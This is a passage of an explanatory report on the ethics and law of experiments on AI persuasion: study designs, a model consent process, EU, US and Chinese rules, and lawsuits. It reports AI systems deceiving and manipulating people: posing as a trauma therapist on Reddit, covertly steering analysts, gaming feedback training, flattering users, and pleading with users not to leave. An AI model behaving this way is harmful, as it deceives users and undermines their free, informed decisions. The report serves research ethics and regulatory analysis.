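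In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), University of Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst sets conditions for a study without prior consent that largely match the Common Rule's. She adds that the knowledge gained must justify the study and that participants must be able to withdraw their data afterwards. A study inside a community also needs permission from whoever looks after it, as a study in a school does. The Zurich experiment did not meet the permission requirement, and Hurst thinks the AI's posing as a trauma therapist would probably have kept the study from counting as low-risk. She admits that she might not have foreseen the false identities if she had been on the committee. A committee can guard against such surprises by asking for a sample of the AI's replies before approving a study.

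### Five ways to study influence

Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, compare experiments of this kind with medical challenge studies, in which doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine. The medical rules require researchers to show that no safer method would work, use the lowest effective dose, and protect people outside the study. In studies of AI influence, the first rule means starting with the least risky design and moving to a riskier one only if the safer one can't answer the research question.

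| Design | What it can show | Main weakness | Cost to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | Whether a system could learn to manipulate | Models may not react as people do | None |
| Existing conversations | What chatbots and users actually do | Can't establish cause | Loss of privacy |
| Paid volunteers who know the purpose | Whether a conversation can change minds | People are on their guard, or unusually attentive | Time, and possibly false beliefs |
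| Volunteers who agree not to know their condition | How people react without knowing what is being tested | Recruitment may still change behaviour | Temporary deception |
| Real users who opt in | Effects over weeks of ordinary use | Volunteers may differ from other users | A worse product, or unexpected harm |

Simulations like those by Williams and colleagues put nobody at risk, but *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found systematic differences between how models and people respond to arguments from r/changemyview.

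Studying existing conversations doesn't change anyone's experience, but it can still upset people who never expected researchers to read their posts. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes researchers who had ethical approval but withdrew their paper after the community it discussed complained.

An experiment can still be useful when volunteers know its purpose. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports experiments in which participants knew they would be talking to an AI, and some still moved by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale. Researchers still have to repair any damage. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers warned participants in the consent form that information in the study might be inaccurate, and required everyone in the conditions that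 promoted a conspiracy theory to complete a corrective debriefing before leaving. Even a questionnaire can do some harm. Sen and colleagues cite an experiment in which survey questions about conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 3%, though the effect mostly disappeared when the questions also offered another explanation.

Volunteers can also consent to studies that withhold some information from them. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people gave consent, faced either a human or an AI persuader, and found out afterwards which it had been. An Anthropic study described in OBOZ.UA's *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями* shows why researchers sometimes need to do this. Fifty professional analysts worked with AI agents that favoured one of two defensible methods at each step, without knowing that a coin toss had decided which.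 When an agent opposed an analyst's initial choice, the analyst switched 60% of the time, compared with 6% when it agreed. Most analysts used their agent's arguments at least once, but only 15% openly acknowledged it. If the researchers had told them about the coin toss, the analysts would presumably have discounted the advice. The drawback is that participants learn afterwards how easily they were steered, so a debriefing should also tell them how common that is.

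### A four-week trial from start to finish

Suppose a university and a chatbot company want to know whether a less sycophantic chatbot helps people judge their own disagreements more fairly. They invite a random sample of adult users to a four-week trial. Half of those who join keep the current version and half get the less sycophantic one. They don't include a more flattering version, because they can answer their question without exposing anyone to more flattery than they already get.

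The team wants to detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, which an earlier study of warning labels treated as the smallest effect worth having. With an 80% chance of detecting it, each group needs

n = 2 × (2.8 / 0.15)² ≈ 697

people who finish. If 30% drop out, about 1,000 people must start in each group.

The team excludes anyone under 18, anyone who has had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania in the past year, and anyone who says they couldn't manage without the chatbot in its present form. The last group might react badly to a sudden change in the chatbot's manner. These exclusions make the trial safer, but they remove some of the people whom flattery may affect most, so the team can't claim that a good result would apply to those people.

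Everyone else sees a consent page before anything changes. It could read:

> We are studying how a chatbot's manner affects the people who use it. For four weeks, you will have either your usual chatbot or a version with a different manner, chosen at random. We won't tell you which one you have, or exactly how they differ, until the end. You may find the chatbot less pleasant or get worse advice. Software will check your conversations for signs of serious distress, and a clinician may contact you. Researchers will read one short account that you write for the study. We ask you to leave out other people's names. The company that makes the chatbot is paying for this study and may use the results to change the chatbot. You can leave at any time, return to your usual chatbot and keep your payment so far. After we explain the study, you will have 60 days to have your data deleted.

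People then answer three questions about the page, such as whether they can leave without losing payment. Anyone who gets one wrong reads the explanation again before deciding whether to take part. They can refuse without penalty and without having to find a hidden setting.

In the third week, each participant writes about a recent disagreement and then discusses it with the chatbot. A week later, they rate from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right and report what they did about it. Three readers who don't know which chatbot the person used read the account and rate the participant on the same scale. The main outcome is the distance between the participant's rating and the readers' average. A chatbot that wrongly persuaded people to blame themselves would also increase this distance, so the measure doesn't treat every apology as a success. The readers see only one side, so they will sometimes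 be wrong, but that problem affects both groups.

Participants answer weekly questions about distress, loneliness and reliance on the chatbot. The team records how much participants use the chatbot but doesn't count more use as a benefit.

A monitoring board of a clinician, a statistician and a representative of users reviews the distress results for each group every week. None of them works for the company or the research team. The team agrees in advance to stop the trial if the number of people whose distress has risen above a clinical threshold is at least 20 higher in one group than in the other. Suppose distress rises above the threshold for 4% of people in any four weeks, or 40 in each group. With weekly checks and complete answers, the rule would stop the trial by chance about 3% of the time. If one chatbot doubled the rate to 8%, the rule would stop the trial about 97% of the time.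 If it raised the rate only to 6%, the rule would miss the problem about half the time, so the board can also stop the trial earlier on its own judgement. Any death or suicide attempt pauses the trial until the board has investigated. People who stop answering get a phone call, because distress may be the reason they stopped.

When the four weeks end, every participant learns which version they had, how the two differed and why the team withheld this. They can reread their conversations and ask a researcher about any advice they followed. The team then asks again for permission to use their data, because they only now know what they agreed to. After two months, the team contacts them once more to check for any delayed harm.

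Researchers should give participants a specific deadline for having their data deleted. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) let participants withdraw their data before the paper was due on 4 May, or until 30 May if they were content for the researchers to remove it from a paper already submitted. The four-week trial allows 60 days and bans the company from training models on the conversations, because removing one person's influence from a trained model would be very hard.

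### People in crisis, children and bystanders

If a participant develops suicidal thoughts after joining the study, either version of the chatbot should give the same clinician-approved crisis response, and a clinician should contact the participant. The participant then leaves the comparison of personalities but still counts in the distress results, because dropping such people from the analysis could make a dangerous chatbot look safe.

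Excluding minors from a trial spares them its risks, but many may already use the product. A team could first study existing conversations, then run a smaller trial with teenagers if the adult trial raised no safety concerns. It would need a parent's permission and the teenager's agreement. Because the teenager may be talking to the chatbot about that parent, the consent form should say what parents can see, which would normally exclude the conversations themselves, and when a clinician would have to tell them about a danger.

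Bystanders are harder to protect because they never see a consent form. In the four-week trial, they include the friend or partner in each disagreement. Asking for their consent would reveal that the participant had discussed them with a chatbot. The team can keep names out of the written accounts, delete the accounts once the readers have rated them, and never contact the other person. It can't stop a participant from acting on bad advice, which is one reason to test a small change in the chatbot's manner rather than a large one.

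AI comments on a public forum affect bystanders, because anyone there can read or answer them. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether r/changemyview's members would still trust that they were arguing with people. Sen and colleagues describe a similar case in software, in which University of Minnesota researchers tested the Linux project's reviewers by submitting flawed code without telling its maintainers. Both cases damaged trust that the whole community relied on. Permission from moderators or maintainers helps, but they can't consent to serious risks on behalf of every member.

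### Studies run jointly with a company

Only the company that runs a chatbot can change it for a random sample of users, and it usually owns the conversations. Academics need its help, but the company may want to influence what they ask or publish. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the Zurich experiment unethical but still want independent experiments on technology. Without such experiments, almost no one but the companies could learn how their products affect people.

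For the four-week trial, the university's ethics board should review the whole study, including the parts that company staff carry out. In the Facebook experiment, Cornell's board did not review the intervention, which the company ran. Everyone involved should have to follow the board's conditions. If the lead researcher leaves the university, the board's approval should lapse until another institution takes over. An independent statistician should hold the list of who got which chatbot. The company may check a draft for users' personal details, but it should not be able to veto publication, because it could then bury a bad result. The team should register its main outcome before the trial starts so that the company can't emphasise whichever measure improved.

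### Should anyone publish unethically obtained results?

The moderators of r/changemyview argued that publishing the Zurich results would encourage other researchers to run similar experiments. Publication brings researchers credit and can help their careers, so refusing to publish removes part of the reward for running them. The university had originally argued that the findings were too important to suppress.

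Although the paper was withheld, news reports repeated its finding that the AI was three to six times more persuasive than people. No peer reviewer had checked how the researchers calculated the human baseline or what happened to the deleted posts. Suppressing a paper can leave its most striking claim in circulation without the details needed to question it.

*How Far Did They Go?* analyzed an archive of the AI's comments that Reddit allowed the moderators to release. It argues that ignoring such episodes doesn't reduce the risk, and that rules for persuasive AI should draw on how such AI has actually behaved. The analysis revealed how often the accounts had invented identities, which the original team's summary doesn't mention. Releasing the archive seems better than either ordinary publication or silence, because the affected community agreed to it, other people did the analysis, and the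 original team got no new paper from it. This approach works less well when the data consist of participants' own words, because reusing those would repeat part of the original wrong.

### How often do papers report ethics review?

A 2021 study cited by Retraction Watch found that only 13.9% of the Reddit-data papers it examined mentioned "institutional review board" or a related term. The figure is five years old and does not cover AI papers in general. Leaving out these terms also does not prove that the researchers did anything wrong, since many such papers only analyse public posts, for which their institutions may not require a review.

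Recent papers on AI persuasion often include a statement about ethics review, but the statements mean different things. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* reports that an ethics committee approved it. The conspiracy study reports that a committee at MIT judged it exempt, although its chatbots argued for false beliefs. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* says it needed no approval because it recruited no participants. A more useful statement would also say what changes the board asked for and whether the researchers made them. The Zurich summary says the university's ethics committee approved the study, so a count of papers that mention ethics review would have included it.

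## What does the law forbid or require?

As of early October 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States has a law written to make chatbot companies ask users' permission before an ordinary A/B test. Most of the relevant rules concern what a chatbot does to people, whether or not it is part of an experiment. Regulators can fine companies and courts can award damages, whereas the ethics committee that assessed the Reddit experiment could only make recommendations.

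### Europe's ban on manipulation

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans certain practices outright in Article 5. It binds providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, which use them professionally. American companies that offer chatbots in Europe have to comply too. The first bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the Commission's guidelines on them are not binding (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*).

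The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divide the ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), into four conditions:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
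4. The result causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A regulator has to establish all four, with a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm.

Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, for example through images flashed too briefly to notice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information that deceives people and undermines their free choice. A chatbot's ordinary factual mistakes may not count as deceptive if the provider has warned users about them, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health.

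The European Commission's guidelines say that an AI system can be "purposefully manipulative" even if no human intended the manipulation. One of their examples is a system that learns manipulative techniques because they "game" training on human feedback, as the chatbots in the simulations by Williams and colleagues did. The guidelines exempt incidental manipulation if the company has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

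Lawyers disagree about whether the Article 5 ban requires intent. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) says that the provider or deployer must intend to cause significant harm. The Commission's guidelines say the opposite, and DLA Piper (2025) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* both conclude that the ban can apply without human intent. Their reading is better because Article 5 covers techniques that merely have the effect of distorting behaviour, but only the courts can settle the question.

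For the third condition, authorities normally consider how a technique affects an average member of the group it reaches. If that group were all users, authorities could miss a chatbot that manipulates 2% of users and treats the rest well. The guidelines therefore let authorities consider the effect on particular individuals when the manipulation is personalised.

Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. The European Commission contrasts two companion apps. One makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, which could lead to serious harm. The other falls outside the ban because it uses human-like features to be more engaging, but no other manipulative practices likely to cause unhealthy attachment. By this standard, a plea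 that keeps someone talking for another half hour is probably legal, but months of pleas that leave them dependent might not be.

The ban also allows lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, gives accurate information and lets people judge for themselves. The chatbots that secretly promoted sponsored e-books would not fit that description, but buying the wrong e-book is not significant harm. EU consumer law does not require significant harm, so authorities need only show that a business practice is likely to lead an average consumer to a purchase they would not otherwise have made. Even accurate information can break consumer law if it is presented in a misleading way.

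A second ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. Like the first ban, it requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. It doesn't require an impaired ability to make an informed decision, because these groups may be less able to protect themselves. Loneliness doesn't count as a specific social situation, since anyone can be lonely, so only the first ban could cover a program that learned to send pleas to lonely adults late at night. Companies can't avoid the second ban by using a substitute for a protected characteristic, such as a postcode that closely tracks poverty.

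The maximum fine for either practice is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a national authority. No authority appears to have announced a fine under either ban.

### Testing on people in Europe

The AI Act generally does not apply to research and testing before a system reaches the market, or to systems made solely for scientific research. The guidelines give studies of how people respond to deceptive AI as an example of permitted research. But the exemption for early testing does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

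Under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, a company may test a high-risk system in the real world before selling it if a national authority approves its testing plan. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules that out. A test may last up to six months and may be extended once, for up to six more. The company must also comply with any ethics review that other laws require.

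The EU AI Act's *Article 61* (2024) requires the company to get people's freely given, informed consent before the test. The company must tell them, among other things, what the test is for, how it will work and what inconvenience it might cause. The Act's *Article 60* lets them leave at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their personal data. It also provides for unannounced inspections.

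These protections resemble those in the four-week trial described earlier, but they don't cover an ordinary A/B test of a chatbot. They apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, education or access to public services, and only before the system goes on sale. A general chatbot is usually already on sale and not high-risk. Reading users' moods doesn't necessarily make it high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, which must use biometric data. That definition excludes a chatbot that guesses from someone's messages that they are lonely, but it might include one that analyses their voice.

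Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU AI Act, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026. The Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system, but it did not postpone the rules on real-world testing. The Act's *Article 61* took effect on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus provisions that extend real-world testing began to apply the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

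Article 60 of the EU AI Act now also covers AI in some regulated products, and *Art. 60a AI Act* lets member states allow tests of AI in others. These changes give companies more ways to test with official approval, but don't extend the consent rule to ordinary chatbots. AKOS, Slovenia's regulator, notes in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that two new bans take effect on 2 December 2026. They concern intimate images and child sexual abuse material, not manipulation. The Omnibus also gives the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

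### What American federal law covers

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead relies on a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to do harm.

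The FTC has used these powers against dark patterns, including designs that led players of the game Fortnite to make unwanted purchases. The privacy group EPIC argues that the FTC and state authorities can also use them against companies that make misleading claims about a chatbot's safety or abilities. A company that told users its chatbot gave honest opinions, while rewarding it for flattery, would be an obvious candidate for such a case.

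In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to provide information about the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. It asked how the companies make money from engagement and test for harm. The FTC can use such orders to study an industry, so receiving one isn't an accusation of breaking the law. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) reports that OpenAI set up a committee of eight experts on users' well-being after the inquiry.

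A bill called the DETOUR Act would have regulated experiments directly. Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced it in 2019, but Congress has not passed it or any later version. The original bill would have banned online services with more than 100 million users from dividing users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments without informed consent. Accepting general terms of service would not have counted as consent. Companies would also have needed an independent board to review such experiments, and would have had to tell users regularly about experiments meant to increase engagement.

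### State laws on companion chatbots

American states have moved faster. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), from a Virginia legislative commission, counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states this year. Sixteen states had passed one by the end of July. The federal government has discouraged burdensome state laws on AI but made an exception for child safety, which is one reason several states focused on minors.

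California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, applies to operators of chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. They must also have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must take measures against sexually explicit material and regularly remind the user to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

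New York's law, in effect since November 2025, also requires a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Operators must tell users that the companion is not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. The state's attorney general enforces the law, so injured users can't sue under it as they can under California's.

To win a case under either law, someone has to show that the operator failed in one of these duties. That is easier than showing that a chatbot manipulated a person, but an operator could meet the duties and still offer a very flattering chatbot. Neither law requires consent before an ordinary A/B test. There appears to be no published court judgment under either law yet.

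Definitions based on companionship may also miss general chatbots that people use for company. JCOTS sees no meaningful policy distinction between these and chatbots sold as companions, because the risks come from the same technology and design features. California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so it may cover some general assistants.

A model bill from EPIC and two other groups comes closer to addressing training on users' reactions. It would ban companies from training chatbots on what minors type and require adults' express consent before using their input for training. Lawmakers in several states have introduced versions. In August 2026, the US Senate's Commerce Committee advanced a separate bill, the Youth AI Privacy Act, but a committee vote doesn't make it law.

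### China's rules on human-like AI

China's rules on AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 went further than the American state laws in several ways. It would have banned emotional manipulation that damages users' mental health, and "emotional traps" that lead people into unreasonable decisions. It would also have barred providers from making it a design goal to replace users' social contacts or make users dependent.

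The draft also required providers to watch for signs of dependence and intervene when necessary. It required companion services to offer an easy exit and barred them from obstructing users who wanted to leave, a ban that would cover many of the replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. Drafts can change before they take effect, so these provisions are better evidence of the regulator's concerns than of companies' exact duties now.

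To watch for dependence, a provider has to analyse people's moods and habits, and it could use the same information to keep them talking. A rule requiring this monitoring protects users only if it also limits what else the provider may do with the results.

### Lawsuits over chatbot design

Families have sued companies over particular deaths and injuries. The best-known case is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. For the strict product liability claims, the parents have to prove that a defect or missing warning contributed to his death, but not that OpenAI was careless.

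The family alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations were but didn't end them, because the company put engagement ahead of his safety, as Fortune (2025) reports. It also alleges that ChatGPT isolated him from the people close to him, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in a court filing that the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, however, states as fact that ChatGPT did not encourage him to seek professional help. The court will need the whole record, because a chatbot could have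 recommended help many times and still made things worse in other messages. *Raine v. OpenAI*, an encyclopedia entry from March 2026, describes the case as ongoing, and no court appears to have decided who was responsible.

In an earlier case, a family sued Character.AI over another teenager's death. The judge allowed most of the family's claims to proceed and rejected the company's argument that its chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

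In another lawsuit, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI argued that the federal case should not go ahead alongside a similar case in a state court. On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt it because of "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) also reports the refusal, which was not a finding about ChatGPT's role in the deaths.

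At least one tribunal, in British Columbia, has ruled against a company over its chatbot, holding Air Canada liable for wrong information the chatbot gave a customer. That case was much simpler than the suicide cases because the tribunal could check the chatbot's answer against the airline's policy. In the suicide cases, courts have to decide how much months of conversation contributed to one person's death.

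### Would these rules have stopped the GPT-4o update?

The table shows how the rules would apply to HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025. It treats every rule as if it were already in force then, although the state laws came later and the DETOUR Act never passed.

| Rule | Releasing HH to everyone | Testing HH on some users |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Possibly illegal, if serious harm was reasonably likely | The same, with no exemption for a live test |
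| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Only if HH exploited a protected vulnerability | The same |
| AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 | Not applicable | Not applicable, because ChatGPT was not a high-risk system awaiting release |
| FTC's powers | Possibly unfair or deceptive | Possibly, but with no specific duty to ask users |
| California and New York | Disclosure and suicide procedures, if ChatGPT counted as a companion | The same, with no duty to ask users |
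| DETOUR Act | Possibly illegal, if the design impaired users' autonomy | Consent and independent review, if the test counted as a behavioural experiment |
| China's rules | Not applicable, because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT there | Not applicable |

The case under Article 5(1)(a) would be strongest if a user had stopped taking medication because HH praised the decision. A regulator could point to OpenAI's written rule against sycophancy, its testers' doubts and its failure to test for sycophancy. OpenAI could reply that the flattery was accidental and that it acted within days. The case would probably depend on whether its precautions were adequate. The many users who merely received too much praise suffered no significant harm, so the ban would not address their cases.

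The ban already applied in April 2025, but member states had until 2 August to name the authorities that would enforce it.

An FTC case would depend partly on what OpenAI had told people. The FTC might argue that the published rule against sycophancy and the vague release note for HH misled users. OpenAI could answer that the rule described how it wanted its models to behave and did not promise that they always would.

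The Raine lawsuit also concerns GPT-4o, but it can't settle any of this because Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI released HH.

### Are the rules too vague or too strict?

A developer can't calculate how much flattery "appreciably impairs" a decision, and even specialist lawyers disagree about whether the European ban requires intent. Vague rules can lead cautious companies to remove harmless warmth while bolder ones risk breaking the law. The European Commission replies, in effect, that each case depends on its facts, and it borrows tests long used in consumer law. More exact rules would also be easier to evade. If a law banned the words "please don't leave", a chatbot trained for engagement could promise one more thing instead.

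That is a good defence of a general standard, but companies still need to know how to comply. The guidelines offer some help by listing precautions that count in a company's favour, such as being open about how a system works, giving users controls and following industry standards. Regulators could add specific tests, such as for sycophancy and for how a system replies when users say goodbye.

Critics can also object that legislators are acting before anyone has shown which designs cause harm. JCOTS recommends legislation despite the thin evidence, because voluntary commitments by social media companies largely failed and a shortage of public data delayed any response. This is a good argument for requiring companies to report what they find, since those reports provide the missing evidence, but it is less convincing for particular remedies. For example, California and New York both require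 operators to disclose that a chatbot is AI, but in the experiment on warning labels, a banner with only that disclosure had no measurable effect on the chatbot's influence. JCOTS sensibly recommends reviewing new laws after they take effect.

Rules on experiments could discourage useful tests, because a company that needs consent to test an update but not to release it may skip the test. A law like the DETOUR Act could reduce this problem by exempting minor tests and requiring similar safety checks before a full release. The European approach largely avoids the problem because Article 5 treats harmful tests and harmful releases alike.

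Companies may also worry that looking for harm will create evidence against them. If a company surveys its users and finds growing dependence, a future opponent could use the findings in court. But under the European guidelines, authorities judge objectively what the company could reasonably have foreseen, so failing to look is not a safe defence. Legislators could go further and require large companies to measure harm in their live tests, so that careful companies are at no disadvantage to those that would otherwise not check.
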